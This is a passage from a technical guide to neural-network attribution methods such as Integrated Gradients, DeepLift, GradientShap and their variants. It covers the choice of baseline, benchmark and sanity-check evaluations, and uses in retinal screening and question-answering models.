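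### Averaging over many baselines

A pixel that matches one baseline rarely matches all of them, so averaging the scores over many baselines reduces the blindness to any one colour. Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues that Sturmfels and colleagues describe, does this for baselines drawn from a distribution D:

score of xi = E[(xi − x′i) · ∂F/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′))],

where E is the average over baselines x′ drawn from D and positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This is the average of the Integrated Gradients scores over all the baselines in D, and the scores sum to F(x) minus the average output over those baselines. In practice D is usually the training data. Software doesn't compute a full integral for each baseline. It draws one baseline and one position at a time, computes a single gradient, and averages the results.

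If the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) are equally likely for the example network, the exact scores are the average of the first two rows of the table, (1.75, −0.75). A single draw gives (0, 0), (3, −1) or (2, −1), depending on the baseline and the position. With 5 draws, the score for x1 is typically off by about 0.5, and with 500 draws by about 0.05. Sturmfels and colleagues also found that expected gradients needs more samples than Integrated Gradients to converge.

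Averaging over baselines takes more computation and can also distort the scores. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. One likely reason is that a photograph's background differs from those of most training images, so the difference xi − x′i is large there.

### GradientShap and DeepLiftShap

Captum has two classes that average over baselines. `GradientShap` is expected gradients with optional noise. For each of n samples, it

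1. adds Gaussian noise ε to the input, giving x + ε,
2. draws a baseline x′ at random from those the user supplied,
3. picks a random point on the line between them,
4. multiplies the gradient there by the difference between input and baseline.

The result is the average

score of xi ≈ (1/n) Σk (xi + εki − x′ki) · ∂F/∂xi (x′k + αk(x + εk − x′k)).

`DeepLiftShap` runs DeepLift against every one of m baselines and averages:

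score of xi = (1/m) Σj (xi − x′ji) · mij,

where mij is feature i's multiplier against baseline j. It doesn't draw anything at random, so the same baselines always give the same scores.

```python
import torch
from captum.attr import GradientShap, DeepLiftShap

refs = train_images[torch.randperm(len(train_images))[:50]]
gs = GradientShap(model).attribute(
    x, baselines=refs, n_samples=500, stdevs=0.0, target=3)
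ds = DeepLiftShap(model).attribute(x, baselines=refs, target=3)
```

`DeepLiftShap` needs memory for every pair of input and baseline. It requires at least two baselines and returns only the average across them, which hides the scores for individual baselines, as the tangermeme guide notes. To get those scores, a user can call `DeepLift` once per baseline.

The names refer to SHAP values, which are Shapley values for a particular way of removing features. SHAP treats a missing feature as unknown and averages the model's output over the values that feature could take, given the known features. Captum's documentation uses two assumptions to relate SHAP values to these classes. One is that the features are independent, so a missing feature's values can come from the baselines regardless of the other features. This assumption fails badly for house prices, because it would combine a floor area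 of 300 square metres with the single room of a small flat.

The other assumption is linearity. `GradientShap` assumes a linear relationship between the input and the baselines, while `DeepLiftShap` approximates SHAP values for a version of the network that DeepLift's rules have made linear. For a model that really is linear, both assumptions can hold and both classes give each feature its weight times its distance from the average baseline, apart from sampling error. For the example network, with the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0), they don't agree:

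| Method | Scores |
|---|---|
| `GradientShap`, no noise, many samples | (1.75, −0.75) |
| `DeepLiftShap` | (2, −1) |
| Shapley values, averaged over both baselines | (1.5, −0.5) |

All three sum to 1. More samples make `GradientShap` less random but don't bring it closer to the Shapley values, because it converges to an average of Integrated Gradients scores. Users who need Shapley values can estimate them with Captum's `ShapleyValueSampling`, which is much slower.

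### Shifting the input by a constant

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* tests how the choice of baseline affects attributions by adding a constant m to every input and changing the first layer's biases from b to b − w · m. This keeps the network's outputs and gradients exactly the same. The paper argues that the explanation should not change either, a requirement it calls input invariance.

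Switching between the two encodings of the digit images changed the Integrated Gradients maps with a zero baseline, just as it had changed the input-times-gradient maps. With a black baseline, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, the maps were identical because the baseline shifted with the encoding. But adding a pattern of boxes to the images, instead of the same number at every pixel, changed the maps even with a black baseline. In another test, a shift calculated from a drawing of a cat made the cat appear in the explanation of a digit. A person looking at the picture would notice the manipulation, but according to the paper, it would be hard to detect in audio or text.

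Tan (2022) replies in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* that the comparison is unfair to the zero baseline because only the input moves. In the example network, subtracting 3 from x1 and adjusting the first bias to match moves the input to (0, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) now corresponds to the original point (3, 0), so Integrated Gradients gives (0, −1), the third row of the table. Moving the baseline to (−3, 0) restores the scores to (1.5, −0.5).

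Integrated Gradients scores stay the same when the input and baseline both shift by m, provided the network's biases absorb the shift completely. The whole line from baseline to input moves by m, the gradients along it stay the same, and m cancels in the difference (x + m) − (x′ + m). Tan nevertheless reports that a cross-shaped shift changed the explanation even after the baseline had moved with it. By the formula, this can't happen if the network absorbs the shift exactly, so something in the set-up probably differed.

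The reply is a convincing defence of Integrated Gradients, but it doesn't help a user who relies on the default baseline of zero. The input that zero represents depends on the preprocessing, so two teams with equivalent models can get different explanations just because one of them normalised its data.

Tan proposes using the input that makes the model's predicted probabilities as even as possible as the baseline, to represent "no information". This input is found once per model by gradient ascent. On small artificial datasets where the relevant features were known, the baselines that gave the most accurate scores were close to this one. The evidence from MNIST is weaker because the relevant features weren't known, so Tan compared the scores with a combination of other attribution methods.

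### Blur and Guided Integrated Gradients

Blur Integrated Gradients changes the path between the baseline and the input. It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Each pixel's score is the sum, over all steps, of its gradient times its change in value. The user chooses only the strength of the starting blur. Flat areas barely change as the image sharpens, so they score low. Kim and colleagues found that the maps tend to follow the edges of objects.

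*Guided Integrated Gradients* uses the model's gradients to choose the path from the baseline to the input. A straight path from a black baseline brightens all pixels together, and any sudden spikes in the gradients along the way affect the scores. The guided path changes only the pixels with the smallest gradients at each step (10% of pixels in Kim and colleagues' runs), so the least important pixels reach their final values first and receive small scores. But because the path depends on the model, the scores for the sum of two models may not equal the sum of their scores.

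Tests disagree on whether the guided and blurred paths score better than the straight line. In Kim and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, both beat it on ResNet18, VGG16 and InceptionV3. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested six other models, including three transformers. In two of their three fidelity tests, the guided path did worse than the straight line on all six models, and in the third it did better on only two. The blurred path beat the straight line on three of the six models in each test. The two papers used different models and different tests, so neither path can be assumed to beat the straight line on a new model.

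### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Kim and colleagues propose Spectral Integrated Gradients, which adds the large structures of an image before the fine detail. It splits the matrix of differences between input and baseline into simple patterns by singular value decomposition, which ranks them by size. The path then adds the largest patterns first, with some overlap. The method took only 16% longer than using a straight-line path and gave the best DiffID in seven of nine combinations of dataset and model. In a pilot study on text, its results approached those of plain Integrated Gradients only when the overlap was large enough to make the two paths similar.

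Most of these comparisons start from a black image. When Kim and colleagues varied the baseline, much of the advantage disappeared:

| Path | Black | Mean colour | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The spectral path is the least sensitive to the baseline, which is useful. But the guided path scores best with the mean colour as the baseline, and with a blurred baseline the straight line scores within 0.01 of the spectral path. In Captum, passing a blurred image as the baseline is also far easier than implementing a new path.

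Geodesic Integrated Gradients takes the shortest path between the baseline and the input, measuring distance by how strongly the model responds. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) prove that, under mild conditions, only such paths satisfy a new axiom called No-Cancellation Completeness, which is meant to prevent the misattributions that straight lines can cause. They present the theory as their main contribution because finding these paths requires approximations that add noise.

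*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) removes the baseline image. It takes up Tan's idea of an undecided model but starts from the image being explained. It finds the shortest path from the model's prediction for that image to equal probabilities for all classes, then changes the image in small, smooth steps so that the prediction roughly follows that path. The scores explain the difference between the original image and the final one, which the model may not be fully undecided about.

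FRInGe beat ten existing methods on five of six ImageNet models at matching the size of the scores to changes in the model's confidence as pixels are added. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.597 on this measure, compared with 0.577 for Blur Integrated Gradients and 0.443 for the straight-line path. Blur Integrated Gradients did best when only the ranking of the pixels counted, perhaps because the test also removed information by blurring. FRInGe has to solve a system of equations at every step, although a simplified version avoids most of that work.

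Myana and colleagues keep the straight-line path but divide each step's change in output among the features differently. Feature i gets a share proportional to exp(gi²/τ), where gi is its gradient and τ controls how even the shares are. The shares add up to 1, so the scores are still complete. On average, the scores were about 47 times as stable under small changes to the input as those of the next-best method, but the method led by only 0.44% on the fidelity tests.

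This stability has drawbacks, because squaring removes the gradient's sign and even a feature with a gradient of zero gets a positive share. For the example network with a baseline of (0, 0), the two squared gradients are equal wherever the output changes, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5) and x2 appears to raise the output. As τ grows, every feature's share approaches the same value, which would be perfectly stable but would not show which features matter.

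## How attribution scores are tested

Testing an attribution method is hard because nobody knows the correct scores for a trained network. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "boat" and the attribution map highlights the water. The method may be wrong, or the map may be correct and the classifier may have a fault, which is that it relies on water. Painting over the water may not show which is true, because the training data contained no photographs altered in this way. Researchers therefore measure other things, such as whether the map highlights the object, whether it changes when the network changes, or how the output changes when high-scoring pixels are removed. Methods that do well on one of these tests often do badly on another.

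### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, using Captum for the gradient and perturbation methods. One classifier was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the others were vision transformers, some with convolutional layers. They ran every method on the same 1,000 photographs, for which the dataset supplies the outline of the object. They did not test DeepLift.

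Two of the tests measure whether high attribution scores fall on the object. The Pointing Game measures how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. These boxes are large and usually central, so a random point lands inside about 61% of the time. The energy-based version measures the share of the map's total score that lies within the object's exact outline, which is 0.18 for a random map.

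| Method | Box: ResNet-50 | Box: ViT-B/16 | Box: EfficientViT-B2 | Outline: ResNet-50 | Outline: ViT-B/16 | Outline: EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Input times gradient | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.90 | – | – | – |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
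| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.27 |

Integrated Gradients scores well on ResNet-50 but barely above chance on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. Its score rises again on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation. Grad-CAM scores well on the first two models but below chance on EfficientViT-B2. Across all pairs of models, the Pointing Game rankings had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of a model's design from that of its size.

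No method put more than 60% of its score on the object, even where Grad-CAM had a perfect Pointing Game result. But location is only a rough guide to correctness, because if a classifier relies on the water around a boat, a correct map should highlight the water instead of the boat.

*HiLRP* (2026) proposes a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for vision transformers and compares it with 14 existing methods on ten models. Each existing method failed on at least one family of models. The paper attributes Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT to the model lacking a final feature grid. Nishankar and colleagues checked and found that EfficientViT does have a 7 × 7 grid, as do several other models. The grid's values varied much less across positions than in Swin, another transformer, which is a more likely reason that Grad-CAM missed the object.

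In both benchmarks, Faithfulness Correlation, a popular test, also failed to separate good methods from bad ones. The test alters a random set of pixels, repeats this many times, and checks whether sets with higher total scores cause larger drops in the output. In Nishankar and colleagues' results, the average correlations lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). The settings may partly explain this, since each trial altered only 224 of 50,176 pixels and each image had 20 trials. With 20 trials, even unrelated numbers produce correlations that scatter around zero by about 0.23, which is similar to the scatter of 0.22 to 0.25 for single images.

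*DeepFaith* (2025) compares attribution methods on ten measures of faithfulness. On one ImageNet model, DeepLift and Integrated Gradients had almost the same average rank (6.9 and 7.0, where lower is better), well ahead of input times gradient at 12.9. On another, Integrated Gradients ranked best at 5.4, followed by DeepLift at 8.4 and input times gradient at 10.7. Comparing the input with a baseline seems to help on these measures, but how the two baseline methods compare depends on the model.

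The ranking of attribution methods on language models also depends on the model, as Arras and colleagues found. Such comparisons often leave out DeepLift. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a library for language models with ten attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and several gradient methods, but not DeepLift. Its two tests are deletion, which removes the highest-scoring words first and tracks how fast the output falls, and insertion, which starts without those words and adds them back.

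### Randomising weights and labels

Much of the caution about attribution maps goes back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which tests whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. The weight test replaces the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compares the maps along the way. The label test trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map stays the same in either test, it can't explain what the network learned.

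They used the image classifier Inception v3 for the weight test, and small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing for both. Captum's developers later repeated the tests and added DeepLift, as Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) report in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. On images, the weight test gave these results:

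| Method | Result when the weights become random | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Map changes: pass | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Map hardly changes: fail | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible: mixed | Adebayo and colleagues |
| DeepLift, `DeepLiftShap`, `GradientShap`, without the final multiplication | Map changes: pass | Kokhlikyan and colleagues |

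The mixed result comes from multiplying by the input. For example, multiplying a row of pixels (0, 0, 5, 4, 0) by two unrelated random gradients, (0.3, −0.8, 0.5, −0.2, 0.9) and (−0.6, 0.1, −0.4, 0.7, 0.2), gives (0, 0, 2.5, −0.8, 0) and (0, 0, −2, 2.8, 0). Both products highlight the same two pixels with opposite signs, so a viewer who sees only absolute values would think the maps agree.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that, on Inception, leaving out the multiplication by the difference from the baseline reduced the visual similarity between Integrated Gradients maps before and after randomisation to about half. They recommend comparing maps with and without this factor, which Captum users can leave out by setting `multiply_by_inputs=False`.

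On text, the factor made little difference. With a BERT model that classifies film reviews, the scores from both versions hardly resembled the originals after randomisation. A word's score is the sum over all the numbers in its embedding, and positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the input's own pattern isn't visible in the scores.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some sanity-check failures come from the choice of task. If an image contains only a digit, a correct map should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may well do the same. The two maps then look alike however good the attribution method is.

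They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the picture. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one. The evidence is example maps rather than averages over many images, and the network had learned to ignore one group of classes. Separating two classes that a network recognises equally well is harder. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps changed far less between such classes than gradient maps did.

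Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Noise drawn anew for each map would score almost perfectly because two noise maps have nothing in common. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, which gives them an advantage in this test.

A randomised network also keeps some of its old behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake in a photograph, random layers above them can't either, and a correct map leaves the lake dark before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose two groups of neurons of equal size feed into a neuron with random weights, and one group is ten times as active as the other. If the strong group's contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weak group at most about a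 3% chance of matching it. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising the bypassed layer may barely alter the output.

They also ran a test that gave the opposite ranking. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better than the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients. Several of the researchers helped develop LRP, but that doesn't explain why guided backpropagation also did well. The two tests may measure different things. To find a patch that matters, a map only needs to be bright in roughly the right area, and guided backpropagation can produce such a map without distinguishing one class from another.

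Binder and colleagues accept that an attribution map should change when the network changes. They advise using randomisation as a pass-or-fail check, but not to rank the methods that pass.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the output falls takes little compute, but the altered images are unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of this mismatch in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on such images still reached 63.5%. Most of the information had therefore survived, and the drop came mainly from the unfamiliar inputs.

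They proposed RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR, which works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the method found the informative pixels.

They trained five ResNet-50 networks for each setting. With 90% of pixels removed, the accuracies on photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and dishes (Food 101) were:

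| Pixels removed by | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random choice | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than random choice in this test. On ImageNet, accuracy after removal was 63.5% for random choice, 66.8% for the gradient, 68.2% for Integrated Gradients and 70.4% for guided backpropagation. The pattern was almost the same at lower removal rates, although guided backpropagation did slightly better than random choice when 10% of pixels were removed. The `smoothgrad_sq` and `vargrad` options of Captum's `NoiseTunnel` clearly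 did best.

The methods did poorly partly because of how the test ranks pixels. Sorting signed scores from highest to lowest leaves pixels with strongly negative scores in the image, even though the network relies on them too. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before sorting, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did slightly better than a random ranking.

Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new network can learn from pixels that the original ignored. If the original recognised cats by the left ear, removing that ear may not reduce the new network's accuracy, since it can learn to use the right one. A correct map would then get a bad score.

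Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that a method can get a good ROAR score without any knowledge of the network. On photographs of birds, accuracy was 71.0% after removing a random half of the pixels, but 28.2% after removing one random rectangle of the same area, because scattered gaps are easier to fill in from neighbouring pixels than a large hole.

They then blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it lowered the accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. This bias toward blurred maps may partly explain why VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad scored best, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

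An alternative that needs less computation is to make the altered images look less unnatural. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) fills each gap with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, plus some noise. The rankings of attribution methods with and without retraining then almost agreed, with a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. The paper's test, ROAD, therefore skips the retraining. Blurry maps still tend to score better, however. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

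### Data with known relevant features

Researchers who generate their own test data know which features carry information about the answer. The DNA sequences used to test DeepLift were generated this way, and XAI-TRIS, CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds do the same with images. According to Nishankar and colleagues' survey of benchmarks, CLEVR-XAI tests only where scores fall on convolutional networks. FunnyBirds also tests faithfulness and includes a standard vision transformer, but none of the newer designs.

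Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR itself on synthetic data. They made examples with 16 features, only four of which depended on the label, and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 irrelevant ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the order had been good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the four relevant features.

Knowing which inputs carry the signal still doesn't tell us which inputs the network uses. Suppose x1 is a signal plus noise, and x2 is the same noise alone. The best model is x1 − x2, which cancels the noise. With a signal of 1 and noise of 2, the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1. With a baseline of zeros, input times gradient, DeepLift and Integrated Gradients all give (3, −2). A benchmark that counts only x1 as relevant would treat the −2 as an error, because x2 alone contains no information about the signal.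 But the −2 is correct, because the model subtracts x2.

### Small changes that alter the map

An attribution map can change greatly while the prediction stays the same. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou as an early demonstration that attackers can manipulate these maps. Kokhlikyan and colleagues describe a later result by Dombrowski and others, who manipulated them with nearly imperceptible changes to the image. The attacker searches for a small change that alters the map as much as possible without changing the predicted class.

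The example network shows why this is possible. At the input (2.01, 1), its output is 0.01 and its gradient is (1, −1). Raising x2 by 0.02 switches off the last ReLU, so the output becomes 0 and the gradient becomes (0, 0). Input times gradient changes from (2.01, −1) to (0, 0). In a large network, a slight change to every pixel can switch many ReLUs at once.

Integrated Gradients changes less in this case, from about (0.02, −0.01) to (0, 0). But its scores can also jump, for example with max(x1, x2) when the two inputs are nearly equal.

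A fragile map can be correct, because the gradient in the example did change, but it is a poor guide for a user who wants an explanation that holds for all photographs that look the same. Replacing ReLU with softplus, a similar function with a rounded corner, makes such attacks harder, although the maps then describe a slightly different network.

### Infidelity and maximum sensitivity

Captum includes two measures that users can apply to their own models. Kokhlikyan and colleagues define infidelity, in their 2020 paper on the library, as

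infidelity = E[(Σi Ii · Φi − (F(x) − F(x − I)))²],

where Φi is the score of feature i, I is a random change subtracted from the input, and E is the average over such changes. The sum is the drop in output that the scores predict, and F(x) − F(x − I) is the actual drop. Lower values are better.

In this form, the measure suits gradients because they are rates of change per unit of input. For example, subtracting I = (2, 0) from the example network's input (3, 1) gives (1, 1) and lowers the output from 1 to 0. The gradient (1, −1) predicts a drop of 2 · 1 = 2, so the squared error is (2 − 1)² = 1.

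Integrated Gradients and DeepLift scores already include the distance from the baseline. For them, the Ii in the sum is 1 if feature i goes back to its baseline value and 0 if it stays. When x2 goes back to 0, the output rises from 1 to 2, a drop of −1. Integrated Gradients gives x2 a score of −0.5, so the squared error is (−0.5 + 1)² = 0.25. DeepLift gives −1, so its error is 0. The other possible removals change the picture:

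| Scores for (x1, x2) | Error, x2 removed | Error, x1 removed | Error, both removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient (3, −1) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1.67 |
| DeepLift (2, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients (1.5, −0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Removing one feature at a time (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

DeepLift beats Integrated Gradients if the test removes only x2, and loses if it uses all three removals equally often. An infidelity value therefore means little without a description of the changes behind it. The following code computes the 0.25 for Integrated Gradients, and then its maximum sensitivity:

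```python
from captum.metrics import infidelity, sensitivity_max

x, ig = tensor([[3., 1.]]), IntegratedGradients(g)

def remove_x2(inputs):
    removed = tensor([[0., 1.]]).expand_as(inputs)
    return removed, inputs * (1 - removed)

infidelity(g, remove_x2, x, ig.attribute(x, target=0), target=0)
sensitivity_max(ig.attribute, x, target=0)
```

Infidelity also depends on the scale of the output. Doubling both the output and the scores quadruples infidelity. In Kokhlikyan and colleagues' tests on Inception, randomising just the last layer reduced the infidelity of Integrated Gradients from 2.84 to 0.06, and randomising more layers raised it as high as 12.7 million. On BERT, infidelity was around 10⁻¹⁷ for both the trained and randomised networks. Values that small suggest that the changes to the input hardly affected the output, in which case the test is little help in judging the scores.

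Maximum sensitivity measures how much the scores can change when the input changes slightly:

maximum sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

Here Φ(x) is the list of scores at x, ‖ ‖ is the size of a list of numbers, and r is the largest change allowed. Captum estimates the maximum by trying random inputs y near x, so it can miss a change that an attacker would find.

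A method that returned (7, 7) for every input would be useless, but its maximum sensitivity would be 0, the best possible value, because Φ(y) − Φ(x) would always be zero. Attention Rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across layers, comes close to this. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, it was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, at 0.09 compared with 2.69 for the gradient, but its maps were nearly flat and its Pointing Game result of 0.64 was barely better than chance.

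### Where the rankings reverse

Several pairs of methods change places depending on the test:

| Methods | One test | Another test |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and gradient | Pointing Game, ResNet-50: Integrated Gradients wins, 0.92 to 0.82 | Retraining, ImageNet, 90% removed: gradient wins, 66.8% to 68.2% |
| SmoothGrad and gradient | Pointing Game, ResNet-50: SmoothGrad wins, 0.97 to 0.82 | Retraining, Birdsnap, 90% removed: gradient wins, 56.1% to 65.0% |
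| Guided backpropagation and gradient | Blurred patches: guided backpropagation wins | Random weights: gradient wins |

Differences between the studies may explain some of these reversals. For example, Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values of all scores, while Hooker and colleagues kept the signs in their main comparison. But rankings also reverse within a single study. On MaxViT-S, another vision transformer, SmoothGrad beat the gradient by 0.70 to 0.58 in the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls near the object. On the same images, the gradient beat SmoothGrad by 0.31 to −0.33 on Faithfulness Estimate, which measures how well the scores match the drops in output as pixels are removed.

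## What each method is used to explain

No attribution method is best on every test, so researchers usually choose one that suits their data and available computing power. Integrated Gradients is common for medical images and text, and DeepLift for DNA. In the most convincing studies, researchers use attribution scores to form a hypothesis about a model, then test it by changing the input or inspecting the network.

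### Photographs and retinal scans

For ordinary photographs, people usually want to know which part of the picture supports a class, and a coarse Grad-CAM map often shows this. Sundararajan and colleagues used Integrated Gradients on an ImageNet classifier and judged that the resulting maps showed an object's distinctive features better than maps from input times gradient. For a cabbage butterfly, the map also marked pixels on the leaf. They judged a handful of examples by eye, which is weak evidence about how often such maps are right.

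Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse for retinal scans, where diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, can first appear as microaneurysms, dots much smaller than one grid square. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades the disease, using a black image as the baseline. The scores clustered on a few spots that looked like lesions, and were positive around the edges and negative inside. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion.

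A negative score inside a dark lesion could also come from the black baseline. Every pixel gets brighter on the way from black to the photograph. If the network responds to dark spots, brightening the inside of a spot lowers the predicted grade, so the inside of the lesion gets a negative score even though its darkness is evidence of disease.

Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, tested whether such maps help doctors. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 images from 1,612 diabetic patients under three conditions. They saw the photograph alone, the photograph with the model's predicted grades, or both of these with a heatmap. For moderate or worse disease, the average results were:

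| Doctors saw | Diseased cases caught | Other cases correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Photograph and predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Photograph, predicted grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Most of the benefit came from the predicted grades. Adding the heatmap raised the share of cases caught by 1.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. On the full five-level scale, grades plus heatmaps made doctors more accurate for patients with the disease (p < 0.001) but less accurate for patients without it (p = 0.006). One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that a heatmap always has a brightest region, even when the network predicts no disease, and a doctor may mistake that region for a lesion. Both kinds of assistance made doctors more confident but slower, though they sped up with practice, most of all with heatmaps.

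*Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), Google's account, says the predictions and heatmaps together improved diagnosis. But in both of its example cases, the doctors who did better had seen only the predicted grades.

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that needs no separate attribution method. The network scores overlapping patches of 33 × 33 pixels separately and averages the scores to get the logit, so each patch's contribution is known exactly and depends only on the pixels inside it. Ophthalmologists had marked lesions in 96% of the regions that the network highlighted. Its maps were more precise than those from Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation on a standard ResNet-50, although a ResNet-50 map that missed the lesions could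 still be correct if that network relied on something else in the image.

Djoumessi and colleagues report that showing doctors the highlighted regions improved accuracy for mild disease by 17.5% and cut screening time by about a quarter. The study was small, with 60 images per condition and six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper. The doctors never saw Integrated Gradients maps, so the study doesn't show which kind of map helps more.

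### Questions answered for the wrong reasons

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues summed the Integrated Gradients scores over each word's embedding to find phrases that a question classifier relied on. The model correctly associated "how many" and "total number" with numeric answers, but it also associated the name "charles" with yes/no questions. In a translation model, Integrated Gradients attributed the German output "und" mostly to "and", and "morgen" mostly to "morning".

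Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, used attribution scores to design attacks. One model they studied answered questions about images with 61.1% accuracy. For the baseline, they kept the image but used an empty question, so the scores divided up only what the question added. They excluded cases where the model gave the same answer to the empty question as to the original.

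The model correctly answered "very" when asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high scores. The model gave the same answer when "spherical" replaced "symmetrical". Across the dataset, generic words such as "what", "there" and "how" often scored highest, while informative nouns often scored low.

Mudrakarta and colleagues tested this pattern in several ways:

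- They deleted every word except "color" from all questions, and the model kept just over half of its accuracy. This is less striking than it sounds, because it kept 44.3% with no question at all.
- They replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun that usually scored low, such as "tweet" or "childhood". The model repeated its answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally got right.
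- They put phrases made of high-scoring generic words in front of the questions, such as "in not many words". Each of three such phrases cut accuracy to between 31.7% and 35.5%. Only 19% of questions survived all three.

As a control, the last test also used three phrases made of words with low attribution scores, such as "tell me". The model answered 46.9% of questions correctly with every one of the three phrases. The scores had therefore identified words that affected the model's answers.

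A second model answered questions about tables by choosing operations, such as selecting a row or finding a minimum. The attributions explained its choice of operation. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the model chose an operation that picks the first row, which was correct only because the table was sorted by rank. On altered tables, its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%. Adding phrases to the questions reduced it to 3.3%.

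Mudrakarta and colleagues also improved an existing attack on a third model, which answered questions about paragraphs. The attack adds a misleading sentence to the paragraph, and it was 50% more likely to work if that sentence contained the highest-scoring nouns from the question. They studied only one model for each task, and all three are older than today's language models. Their numbers therefore don't carry over to newer models, though the procedure does because it needs only attribution scores and edited questions.

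### Binding patterns in DNA

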